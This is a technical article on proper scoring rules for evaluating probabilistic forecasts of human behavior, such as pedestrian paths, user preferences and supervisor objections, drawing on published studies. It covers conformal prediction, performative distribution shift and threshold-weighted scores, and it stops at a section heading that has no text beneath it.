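The correct model's covariance matrix has no inverse unless positions vary within each side, so suppose that people's positions also vary independently at each pillar, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The expected score is then −1.91 for the correct model and 2.02 for the independent one. But a single bell curve with the correct mean and covariance also gets −1.91, even though its most likely path runs straight through both pillars. Apart from constants, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is the log score of a bell curve, so it penalizes wrong correlations but doesn't distinguish a forecast with separate peaks from a single-peaked one with the same mean and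 covariance.

A developer can also score only the feature that matters to the planner. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, prove that a proper score remains proper when the same transformation is first applied to the forecast and the outcome. The transformation could reduce each path to whether the person switched sides. The correct model gives switching a probability of 0 and gets a Brier score of 0, while the independent model gives it 50% and gets 0.25 (without the factor of 2). This score ignores everything else about the path, but a developer who sees a bad result knows which feature the model got wrong.

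### Adding up the steps without losing the sequence

Scoring step by step is safe for the log score if the model sees what the person really did before each step. The probability of a sequence is the probability of the first action, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(a_1,\dots,a_T)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

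The correct model scores 1 bit at the first pillar and 0 bits at the second because, given the first choice as input, it predicts the second with certainty. The independent model scores 1 bit at each. Developers usually score language models this way, one piece of text at a time, with the real earlier text as input.

A planner that looks several steps ahead has to feed the model's own predictions back in as history, because most of the real history hasn't happened yet. Suppose people always keep to one side as they pass 50 pillars, and two models both give a 1% chance of a first switch at each pillar after the first. After a switch, one model predicts that the person stays on the new side, and the other predicts random weaving. Because people never switch, the test data never contain the histories on which the models differ. Both get the same log score of 1.71 bits for the whole corridor,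 only 0.71 bits worse than the true distribution. But when the models run on their own output, 39% of the simulated walks include a switch, and in those walks the second model's forecast is useless after the switch.

Imitation models can drift over long runs. The energy score can detect this drift because a developer computes the score from complete simulated walks, including the ones that went wrong.

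### How often the scores find the mistake

Even under a proper score, the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong forecast may be too small to notice. In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) considered two perfectly correlated quantities that follow bell curves. A forecast that gets each quantity right but treats them as independent has an energy score only 7.4% worse than that of a perfect forecast. The gap grows with more quantities but never reaches 15%. It shrinks quickly for smaller errors, so if the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast has 0.4, the score is less than 2% worse.

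In the pillar example, the independent model's energy score is 21% worse than the correct model's, so the limit for bell curves doesn't apply to forecasts with separate peaks. With twelve pillars, the gap is about 40%. These cases are unusually easy, though, because each real sequence is far from most of the sequences the independent model generates.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, object that a percentage difference between scores means little by itself. Even a 2% difference is easy to detect if the score hardly varies from case to case, so they compared the average difference with its standard error. By that test, the energy score did about as well as the other scores in their simulations, including at detecting wrong correlations.

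They also proposed replacing each step's outcome with its PIT value, the probability of a value at or below that outcome. This removes the differences between the steps' distributions and leaves only the dependence between steps, which statisticians call the copula. An energy score computed on the copula distinguished correct from incorrect dependence very clearly. But the conversion requires the true distribution of each step, which a developer can only estimate.

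Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, reached a different conclusion with more realistic data. They fitted eight models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, treated each model in turn as the truth, and checked which scores could distinguish it from the others. The variogram score with *p* = 0.5 did best overall, ahead of the energy score and the variogram scores with *p* = 1 and *p* = 2. A small *p* makes the score sensitive to slight differences between steps, whereas *p* = 2 lets a few large differences dominate.

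In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic comparison of scores. They built 19 kinds of faulty forecast and adjusted the size of each fault until the log score, computed from the exact density, detected it 80% of the time. Then they measured how often other scores detected the same fault from samples. The test used 30 real outcomes and allowed false alarms 5% of the time, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance. The table shows each score's detection rate at its best sample size, averaged over problems with different numbers of variables.

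| Fault in the forecast | Log score | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean too high | 80% | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Correlation missing between all variables | 80% | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlation missing within pairs | 80% | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| One peak missing | 80% | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| One peak too many | 80% | 9% | 13% | 9% | 8% |

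The CRPS here is an average over the separate variables, so it could not detect the correlations between them. The Dawid-Sebastiani score detected them best, but it had an advantage because the data in those tests followed bell curves, as the score assumes. On a missing or extra peak, every score based on samples performed close to chance. To match the log score on missing correlations, the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of real outcomes instead of 30.

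These faults were deliberately subtle. In the tests with peaks, the faulty forecast had the right mean and covariance, so checking those would not have revealed the fault. Marcotte and colleagues also tried larger faults on a model of solar power production, with nearly 10,000 variables and 100 samples per forecast. Removing all correlations reduced the profit of a simulated power company by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores detected this every time, while the CRPS did no better than chance. Adding a small constant to every forecast reduced profit by 5.1%. The CRPS always detected this fault, but the energy score detected it 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%.

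No score based on samples was reliable for both faults, which is a good reason to use at least two scores. More test cases would also help, and they are often available. For example, researchers using one popular electricity dataset typically test on only 7 of its 5,790 time points. How each of these scores responds to different errors is still an open question, according to *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025).

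### Models that only produce samples

The log score did best in these tests partly because it had the exact density. For a model that only generates paths, the log score depends on how wide developers make the bell curves they place on the samples. A common method, Scott's rule, sets this width from the spread and number of samples. For positions along a line, the width is the samples' standard deviation times *n*^(−1/5), where *n* is the number of samples.

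The rule works badly when there are few samples and they form separate peaks. Suppose a model puts 10 of 20 samples at −1 m and 10 at +1 m. The rule gives each curve a standard deviation of 0.56 m, so the estimated density at the pillar between them is about 40% of the density at the peaks. With 2,000 samples, the curves are narrow enough that the estimated density there is almost zero. Petit and colleagues used the rule with 20 samples in some of their comparisons of aircraft forecasts, and describe the result as an approximation to the log score that is not exactly proper.

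Whole paths are much harder. A path of 12 positions on a plane has 24 dimensions, so the exponent in the rule becomes −1/28. Even with 2,000 samples, the curves are 76% as wide as the overall spread, and separate routes blur together. *SocialVAE* (2022), a model of pedestrian movement, uses 2,000 samples but estimates the density at each time step separately. This keeps the peaks visible but loses the links between steps.

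The usual formula in pedestrian research, given in *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023), averages over people as well as over steps, so it also misses whether two friends will pass on the same side. In *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024) propose scoring paths with the energy score, which doesn't require a probability density. They warn against averaging it over time steps. In one of their examples, two forecasts both scored 0.25 with averaging, but 0.297 and 0.703 on the joint score.

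Small samples also bias the energy score and the CRPS. With *M* samples, the plain estimate is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}\lVert x_m-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{l}\lVert x_m-x_l\rVert$$

The double sum includes each sample's distance to itself, which is zero, so on average it understates the distance between two independent draws and the forecast gets too little credit for its spread. At the single pillar, where 60% of people go left, the model with the best expected CRPS would give left a probability of 70% if the developer draws two samples, 62.5% with five and 60.5% with twenty. If 80% of people went left, the best model with two samples would give left a probability of 100%.

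The "fair" version of the score replaces *M*² with *M*(*M* − 1), which removes the bias. At the pillar, 60% is then the best probability for any number of samples above one. But the correction requires independent samples (*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, 2026).

If a model always outputs one path on each side of the pillar, its average error is 1 m whichever way the person goes, and the correction for spread is also 1 m. Its fair CRPS is therefore a perfect 0, better than the true distribution's 0.48. For this reason, developers shouldn't use the fair score on a set of paths that a model has chosen to be different from each other, such as the six that driving benchmarks often require.

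Density estimates have a similar bias. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) shows that the ordinary log score of a bell curve fitted to the samples can rank a simple or biased weather forecast with many samples above a better one with few. It derives a correction for bell curves. For forecasts with separate peaks, the simplest way to avoid the bias is to draw the same large number of samples from every model.

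### What a model learns from its score

The choice of score also matters in training. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, trained versions of a global weather model that differed mainly in the score they were trained to minimize. Like a sequence of actions, a weather map can look right at each point while the overall pattern is wrong.

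They first compared the CRPS at each point of the map, an energy score for the whole map, and a "graph" energy score for each point together with its 16 nearest neighbors. The graph score is local and can miss errors in how distant places vary together, so they added a small amount of the whole-map score to it.

The training loss combined 95% of the fair CRPS with 5% of the plain one because, under the fair version alone, if nine of ten samples are exactly right, the tenth can be anywhere and the score is still 0. The later stages of training also ran each model on its own output for up to twelve steps.

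The three models forecast large-scale weather in 2022, a year outside the training data, about equally well. The graph version did somewhat better in the tropics and the whole-map version somewhat worse. The choice of score affected fine detail more. In a second experiment, the team trained twelve smaller models and measured how much of the variation in their forecasts occurred at each scale, from continents down to local patterns. Neither the point-by-point CRPS nor the whole-map energy score gave realistic variation at small scales.

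Two methods of scoring each spatial scale separately made the models' forecasts more realistic. One smooths the map by different amounts, from about 100 km to 800 km, takes the differences between the smoothed versions, and scores each resulting layer. The other breaks the map into waves of different lengths and scores those. The wave method helped less until Lang and colleagues also adjusted how much each band of wavelengths counted, after which the two methods' results looked very similar. They conclude that these weights can matter at least as much as the method, and that the choice between the CRPS and the energy score matters less. They chose the weights roughly and used small models with short training, so larger models might depend less on the weights.

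A score for human paths could hide small details in the same way. Suppose a predicted path is 2 m to the wrong side of the actual path at each of 12 steps. The distance between the predicted and actual paths is 6.93 m. If the model also misses a brief hesitation, adding an error of 0.5 m at one step, the distance rises only to 6.95 m. A robot may need to predict that hesitation to avoid a collision, but training on whole-path distance barely penalizes a model for missing it. A developer could score the route and the step-to-step changes separately, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

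## How does forecasting people differ from forecasting weather?

Meteorologists developed many of the scores described so far, but people differ from weather in ways that affect scoring. An experimenter can put a hundred people in the same situation, while a particular day's weather happens only once. People also have lasting habits, so a forecast can be accurate for a crowd but wrong about every person in it. Finally, carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but people react to what an assistant does, and the assistant chooses its actions based on their predicted reactions.

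### Comparing a forecast with observed frequencies

If 100 people walk towards the pillar and 57 pass on the left, a developer can compare a 60% forecast directly with the observed 57%. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* that researchers should report a model's quality this way. They study models of how people play strategic games and propose five requirements, or axioms, for any measure of such a model's quality.

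Under the axioms, one forecast is closer than another to a set of frequencies only if its probability for every action is at least as close to that action's frequency, without overshooting it, and strictly closer for at least one action.

1. **Sample Pareto-alignment:** on any given data, a forecast that is closer to the observed frequencies scores better.
2. **Distributional Pareto-alignment:** a forecast that is closer to the true distribution has a better expected score on new data.
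3. **Empirical distribution sufficiency:** the score depends only on the observed frequencies, not on the order or number of observations.
4. **Counterfactual Pareto-regularity:** if the forecast stays the same and the observed frequencies are closer to it in one group than in another group of the same size, the score is better for the closer group.
5. **Zero minimum:** a forecast that equals the observed frequencies scores 0.

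The first two axioms go further than propriety because they also rank some pairs of wrong forecasts. This matters because a simple model of behavior can rarely produce the true distribution. The other three axioms make the score itself interpretable.

Scoring rules fail the last two axioms. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of players will defect and 40% will cooperate, and six of ten players defect. The forecast matches the group exactly, yet its Brier score is 0.48. In a second group, nine of ten defect. The forecast is now wrong by 30 percentage points, but its Brier score improves to 0.36. Each defector adds 0.32 to the total and each cooperator adds 0.72, so the average falls as the share of defectors rises.

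This happens with every scoring rule. The average score weights each action's score by how often people took that action, so it is lowest when everyone takes the action with the lowest score, even if that matches the forecast poorly. Zero minimum fails because a scoring rule scores each person separately. For a single person who defects, a forecast of 100% has to score better than one of 60%, so the 60% forecast always gets some penalty, which averaging over people can't remove.

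d'Eon and colleagues recommend the squared distance between the forecast probabilities *f_a* and the observed frequencies *o_a*. It is 0 for the first group and 0.18 for the second. It meets all five axioms, as does a whole family of related measures, but none of the others is in wide use. Expanding the squares shows how it relates to the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_a (f_a-o_a)^2+\Big(1-\sum_a o_a^2\Big)$$

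The last term depends only on what people did, so the two measures always rank models the same way on the same data. d'Eon and colleagues therefore don't object to training a model on the Brier score, but they do object to reporting it as a measure of how well the model did.

Their case against the Kullback-Leibler divergence is weaker for an assistant that has to plan for rare actions. They object that the divergence is infinite for any forecast that rules out something people did. In their example, 1 person in 100 takes the first of three actions, 19 take the second and 80 take the third. The forecasts (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8) both get an infinite divergence, although the second is nearly right. Squared distance separates them, at 1.30 for the first and 0.0002 for the second. But it adds only 0.0001 for ruling out the rare action, which is far too little if that action is a person stepping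 in front of the robot.

A model also looks worse in situations that fewer people have faced. Even the true distribution *p* has an expected squared distance of (1 − Σ*p_a*²)/*n* from the frequencies among *n* people. With a true split of 60% and 40%, this is 0.048 for ten people and 0.48 for one. Subtracting an estimate of this amount removes the bias, but some scores then fall below zero, and the estimate needs at least two people per situation.

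When each situation occurs only once, the squared distance is the same as the Brier score, so it loses its advantages. d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that their last three axioms have little force in this case or for continuous outcomes such as positions. An assistant rarely has the same conversation twice, so a developer would have to group similar conversations. d'Eon and colleagues leave open how to do that.

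### Several futures for one pedestrian

Recordings of real streets have the same limitation, because each pedestrian takes only one path. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, worked around this by rebuilding real scenes in a driving simulator. Ten people watched the first five seconds of a scene and then steered a pedestrian onwards. The Forking Paths dataset has 750 paths for 127 pedestrians, an average of 5.9 each.

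For each of these futures, the researchers took the error of the closest of 20 predictions, then averaged the errors, so a model could no longer do well by covering only one future. With a camera angled down at 45 degrees, their own model, Multiverse, had an average error of 169 pixels. Social GAN, which produced 20 different paths, and Next, which produced one path that the researchers copied 20 times, both had an error of 187 pixels, so Social GAN's variety gained it almost nothing on this measure. The log score separated Multiverse from the others more clearly, at 2.2 for the first predicted step, compared with 8.3 for Next and about 10 for Social GAN.

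But the dataset can't show whether a model's probabilities are right, because Liang and colleagues told each person which destination to walk to. If they had sent half of the participants to the left of our pillar and half to the right, the data would show an even split regardless of which side people prefer. The dataset therefore tests whether a model covers the plausible paths, and a developer who needs the probabilities of those paths has to let people choose for themselves.

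### How well could any model do?

A noise ceiling is the best result any model could achieve given how much people vary. At the pillar, no model can have an expected Brier score below 0.48 unless it has more information about each person. Researchers who study ratings usually express the ceiling as a correlation. They split the raters into two random halves and measure the correlation *r* between the halves' average ratings. The reliability of the full average is then about 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and its square root is the highest correlation we could expect a model to reach.

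A model can match one half of a human sample better than the other half does, because its prediction is free of the sampling noise that affects each half. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared rankings of survey questions by how much the answers varied with ideology. The rankings from the two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35, while the ranking from a language model trained on an earlier year's answers correlated at 0.47 with a half. A perfect prediction would correlate at about √0.35 = 0.59 with a half, so the model could still improve.

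Completeness turns the ceiling into a percentage. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

where *E* is the expected error of a naive rule, the model, or the best possible prediction from the same information. They estimate the best possible prediction with a lookup table. For each situation, the table predicts the average or most common response that other people gave, which works if many people faced each situation.

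In one test, 179 students put a value on each of 50 lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people treat risk, had a squared error of 67.4, compared with 103.8 for the naive rule and 65.6 for the table, so the theory was 95% complete. Another test predicted people's moves in games they had not played before. A leading model was wrong 49% of the time on one set of games and 44% on another. The second set was easier to predict, and the model was about equally complete on both (68% and 67%). The best model of how people make up "random" coin flips was only 24% complete.

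*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that several studies have found economic models nearly complete on their data. But completeness depends on the information the model may use, so a nearly complete model may still leave much to predict. In the pillar example, the naive rule of "50% each way" has a Brier score of 0.50. The base-rate model scores 0.48, which is the best possible for a robot that can't see people's eyes, so the model is 100% complete. If the robot can see them, the best possible score is 0.21, and the same model is only 7% complete. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes the general point that error is "irreducible" only relative to a given set of information.

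Completeness has the same faults as the error measure it uses. With squared error, a forecast of "the middle" at the pillar would be 100% complete. The 95% for prospect theory likewise measures only how well it predicts the average value people put on each lottery. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, extends completeness to whole distributions by replacing the error with a proper score such as the CRPS. Using data from the same experiment, Einsiedler found that expected utility theory, an older model of risk, couldn't reproduce how widely people's answers varied, even when its parameters could differ from person to person.

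### Right about the crowd, wrong about each person

Suppose users ask an assistant to tidy up a paragraph. Half always want light corrections, and half always want a full rewrite. A model that gives each option a 50% probability for every user is perfectly calibrated, and its squared distance from the observed frequencies is zero. But it is wrong about every user, because each user's preference is completely predictable.

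Say a wrong guess loses 10 points and asking the user first loses 3. With a 50% forecast, either guess has an expected loss of 5 points, so the assistant asks. If someone makes 20 such requests, it asks 20 times and loses 60 points. With a model that retains the user's first answer, the assistant needs to ask only once and loses 3 points. The first model's Brier score is 0.50 on every request, while the second model's average is 0.025.

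The developer can find this error only by linking each user's requests. With one request per user, the data would look the same if every user chose at random each time. When the same people appear in every situation, d'Eon and colleagues suggest treating each person's whole list of actions as one outcome. They warn that the number of possible lists grows exponentially, and 20 requests with two options each give more than a million. Scoring each request separately, but letting the model use the person's earlier requests, is more practical.

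Einsiedler judges forecasts for individuals against a different baseline, the distribution for the whole population, so a model gets credit only for information about the particular person. In the example, the 50% model is 100% complete as a description of the population and 0% complete as a forecast for individuals. A new user is still a problem for either model because the assistant has no earlier requests to go on, so it should ask once.

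### When raters disagree

Researchers who collect human ratings often average them and treat disagreement as noise. This makes sense if each item has one correct rating that people report imperfectly. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses that assumption to compute a ceiling on a model's score, which an ideal model would reach by predicting the underlying rating without error. It also computes a lower ceiling for a model that agrees with the other raters only as well as a typical person does.

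An assistant deals with one person at a time, so it often needs to forecast how much people disagree. Suppose all reviewers give one draft 3 out of 5, while half give another draft 1 and half give it 5. Both drafts average 3. The first is safe to send to any reviewer and the second is risky, but a model trained on average ratings can't distinguish them.

Majority votes discard even more information. If a developer labels each situation at the pillar with what most people did, every label is "left", and the model that scores best is one that wrongly gives "left" a probability of 100%.

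Averaging can also make a model look more useful for this purpose than it is. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a model that predicts how safe a place looks to pedestrians. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with the average rating of each image but only 0.12 with single ratings. The highest possible correlation was about 0.74 for the averages and, given an estimated reliability of 0.138, about 0.37 for single ratings. The model therefore reached roughly a third of what was possible in both cases. Collecting more ratings per image would raise the first limit but not the second, because a new person's rating would be no easier to predict.

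Some disagreement is noise, since the same person may rate the same thing differently on two days. A developer can separate this noise from lasting differences between people only by asking some people to rate the same thing twice, and by keeping every rating with a record of who gave it.

### People react to the plan

So far, the person at the pillar has ignored the robot. Suppose that in all the recorded data the robot waited and 60% of people passed on the left. One model predicts the same split whatever the robot does. Another predicts that if the robot heads right, 95% of people will make way by going left. A third predicts that people will misread that movement and 70% will go right. All three predict the 60% split when the robot waits, so they have the same log score on the recorded data, 0.971 bits.

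The three models disagree about what would happen if the robot set off to the right. The expected penalty would be 4 under the first model, 0.5 under the second and 7 under the third. No score on the old data can show which is correct, because the robot never set off to the right in that data, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

When a robot changes its policy, it also changes the behavior it has to predict. Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift in *Who Moved My Distribution?* They build on research into performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

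### The planner finds the model's mistakes

An assistant chooses the action with the best predicted response. Even if people's behavior stays the same, that response may look best because the model has overestimated it.

Suppose an assistant can phrase a request for approval in ten ways. Nine have a true approval rate of 70%, and the model's forecast for each is equally likely to be 10 percentage points too high or too low. The tenth has a true rate of 78%, which the model predicts exactly. The forecasts are unbiased, but there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the nine is forecast at 80%. The assistant then picks a phrasing with an 80% forecast and a true rate of 70% over the one with a true rate of 78%.

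An ordinary test would hardly reveal this, because the errors, averaged over the ten phrasings, add only 0.018 to a Brier score of about 0.41. A model that rated every phrasing 15 points too low would score worse, adding 0.045, but it would still lead the assistant to the best phrasing because it ranks them correctly. As the assistant searches more phrasings, the first model becomes more likely to mislead it, even if the model's average accuracy doesn't change.

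*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The car kept clear of a region around the pedestrian's predicted path that was supposed to contain the real path 90% of the time. When the researchers set the region's size once and never updated it, its radius was about 0.54 and the real path almost never stayed inside. A method that allowed for the pedestrian's reactions needed a radius of about 0.78, and its region contained the real path at least 90% of the time. The plans based on outdated data scored better on the planner's objective because their region was too small.

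### Testing under the assistant's own policy

The most direct remedy is to run the assistant, record its forecast just before each action, and score only those forecasts. In the phrasing example, users would approve 70% of the time after forecasts of 80%, and the gap would reach twice its standard error after about 84 requests. If the developer then lowers every 80% forecast to 70%, the assistant switches to the phrasing whose actual approval rate is 78%.

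That repair changes what the assistant does, so the old record no longer describes its behavior and the developer has to test again. Early tests can also be risky, because the assistant is acting on a model that nobody has checked under these conditions. A simulator or a cautious first policy reduces the risk, but a simulator is a model of human behavior and has to be checked too.

### Adjusting confidence on the spot

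A robot can also check its human model while it watches someone move. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this with the noisily rational model, in which β sets how strongly people favor the best action. They treat β as the robot's confidence in the model. After each step the person takes, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten possible values of β, gradually giving older steps less weight.

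An example with two confidence values shows how quickly this works. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the next step will be towards the expected goal if confidence is high, and a 50% chance if it is low. If high and low confidence are equally likely at first, the overall forecast is 70%. After one step away from the goal, the probability of high confidence falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, and the forecast falls to 57%. After a second such step, the probability of high confidence is 4% and the forecast is 52%.

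Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past. In some walks, people went around a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about. The version that adapted its confidence in its model almost always kept a safe distance from them, while the versions with fixed high or low confidence came closer and took longer to reach their goal. When people walked to a goal missing from the quadcopter's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, adapting made little difference.

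The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, and the people in the replayed walks couldn't react to it. Lowering the confidence only spreads the forecast out. The wider forecast indicates that the person isn't heading for the expected goal, but not where they are going instead.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, update the probabilities of goals and confidence levels together and simulate many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. The method produces multi-peaked forecasts 125 times a second, and they demonstrated it on a real robot moving among several people. The goals must come from a list, and the method keeps the current probabilities fixed during each forecast.

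### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a region around a forecast and guarantees how often the region will contain the outcome, even if the model is poor. The developer collects past cases, measures the model's error in each, and sorts the errors. With 99 past walks and a target of 90%, the region's radius is the 90th smallest error. A new person's path then has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the region.

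The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution. It does not ensure that the region is useful. At the pillar, a forecast of "the middle" is off by 1.2 m for the 40% of people who go right. With enough data, the 90% radius will almost certainly be 1.2 m, so the region runs from −1.4 m to +1 m. It contains everyone, but it covers the pillar and both sides, so a robot that must stay out of it can only wait. A method that allowed two separate regions would show the gap, though the robot would still have to avoid both sides.

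The guarantee is also an average over people. A 90% region could always contain the paths of nine people in ten and never contain the tenth person's. The probability is taken over random draws of both the past cases and the new one, so an unlucky set of past walks can produce a region that is too small for everyone who comes later. Binny and Dixit use a version that accounts for this by giving the probability of drawing such a set.

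When a robot changes its plan, the people around it walk differently, so their movements are no longer exchangeable with earlier data. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that methods that adjust the prediction region during use need a long warm-up before their guarantee means much. Its own method simulates how people would respond to each plan and recomputes the region, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the simulation is.

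Binny and Dixit run the robot, measure the errors under its current policy, set a new region, and repeat. They prove that the region converges if each change in it leads to a smaller change in the next one. In simulations with two or three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods, but the other agents were planning programs, not people.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also want each new plan to be safe before the robot tries it. They add a margin to the region based on how much the plan has changed:

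$$r_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ q+L\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here *q* is the radius measured under the old plan, π is the robot's planned controls, and *L* limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in those controls. In the car simulation, the extra margin kept the real path inside the region at least as often as intended. Without it, the region updated after each round almost always missed the real path in the early rounds, but recovered later. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, no method caused any collisions. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

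The method needs a safe first plan and a reliable value for *L*, which is hard to get when behavior has separate peaks. If a robot at the pillar moves 10 cm to one side and the person switches from left to right, the person's path shifts by 2 m. *L* then has to be at least 20, and higher still if a smaller movement could trigger the same switch. With a margin that large, the robot would have to change its plans in tiny steps or wait for everyone.

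## How should a score count the mistakes that matter most, as in oversight?

If a conformal region misses one person in ten, its coverage rate is the same however harmful those misses are. Yet some wrong forecasts do far more harm than others. An assistant that wrongly expects its supervisor to object will ask a needless question, but one that wrongly expects approval may do something the supervisor would have stopped.

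Suppose the assistant can ask before each step, for a penalty of 1 point, or act at once, for a penalty of 20 points if the supervisor would have objected and none otherwise. For simplicity, the supervisor's answer is always right. If the probability of an objection is *p*, the average penalty for acting is 20*p* points, so the assistant should ask when *p* is above 5%. Half of the cases are routine, with a true objection rate of 1%, and half are sensitive, with a rate of 8%. A developer has to choose between two human models, M and N.

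| Human model | Routine | Sensitive | Brier excess | Log excess | When the assistant asks | True cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 1% | 8% | 0 | 0 | Sensitive cases | 0.6 |
| M | 1% | 4% | 0.0008 | 0.008 | Never | 0.9 |
| N | 4.5% | 14% | 0.0024 | 0.019 | Sensitive cases | 0.6 |

The excess is the gap between a model's expected score and that of the true rates. The Brier score here omits the factor of 2, and the log score uses natural logarithms. M does clearly better on both scores because it is exactly right about routine cases and closer than N on sensitive ones. But M's 4% is below the threshold, so the assistant acts in every sensitive case, with an average loss of 1.6, when asking would have kept the loss to 1. With N, the assistant makes the best choice in both kinds of case, even though N is wrong about both.

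### The decisions inside a score

The reversal comes from how proper scores are built. A needless question wastes 1, and acting against an objection costs 19 more than asking would have. Dividing both by 20 gives 0.05 and 0.95, which are the threshold and 1 minus the threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe a simple score of this kind for every threshold θ:

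$$S_\theta(p,y)=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p>\theta\\ 1-\theta & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p\le\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *y* is 1 if the supervisor would have objected and 0 if not. Up to technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of these simple scores, a result that dates from the 1960s:

$$S(p,y)=\int_0^1 S_\theta(p,y)\,h(\theta)\,d\theta$$

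The function *h* sets how much each threshold counts. For the Brier score, *h* is 2 at every threshold. If there is no objection, the integral of 2θ from 0 to *p* gives *p*², which is the Brier score for that outcome. For the log score, *h* is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a 5% threshold counts about five times as much as a 50% threshold, and a 1% threshold about 25 times as much.

A forecast leads to the wrong choice only at thresholds between the forecast and the true rate. M leads to the wrong choice on sensitive cases at thresholds from 4% to 8%. N does so on routine cases from 1% to 4.5% and on sensitive ones from 8% to 14%. The Brier and log scores add up the damage over all of these thresholds, and N's total is larger. But the assistant uses only one threshold, 5%, and at that threshold only M leads to the wrong choice.

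Every general-purpose score assumes something about how much each kind of mistake matters. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that proper scores with a limited range correspond to decision problems with limited payoffs, and vice versa, so choosing such a score amounts to choosing a decision problem. Accuracy scores predictions only at a threshold of 50%. M and N have the same accuracy, 95.5%, because neither ever gives an objection more than a 50% chance. Yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences covered in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to survey 2,610 papers.

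A developer who doesn't know the threshold can plot the average of *S*_θ against θ for each model. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram. If one model's curve is lower everywhere, that model does better on every proper score. If the curves cross, which model does better depends on the weights, as it did for two solar flare forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). The order may reverse over only a small range of thresholds. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) reports official forecasts that did worse than automated ones only for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%.

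### Scoring a range of thresholds

Between one exact threshold and all possible thresholds there is a middle course. Flores and colleagues score a forecast only over a plausible range, from *a* to *b*. They move any probability outside the range to its nearer end, which they write as "clip", and compute

$$\big(\operatorname{clip}(p)-y\big)^2-\big(\operatorname{clip}(y)-y\big)^2$$

This score is proportional to the average loss over the thresholds in the range. It is proper but not strictly proper, because any two forecasts beyond the same end of the range get the same score.

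Suppose the developer expects the loss from asking to stay between 0.6 and 1.4, which corresponds to thresholds from 3% to 7%. N's excess is then 0.00041 and M's is 0.00075, so N does better on the clipped score. With thresholds from 1% to 10%, the two are almost equal, at 0.00081 and 0.00080. The developer therefore needs some justification for the range, such as a record of how long supervisors take to answer.

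Flores and colleagues tested the idea on predictions of breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but the recommended cutoff varies from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained with a focus on a 2% cutoff, had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the alternatives (0.0415 against 0.0263) but the best clipped score over the disputed range (0.000545 against 0.000662).

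### The forecaster's dilemma

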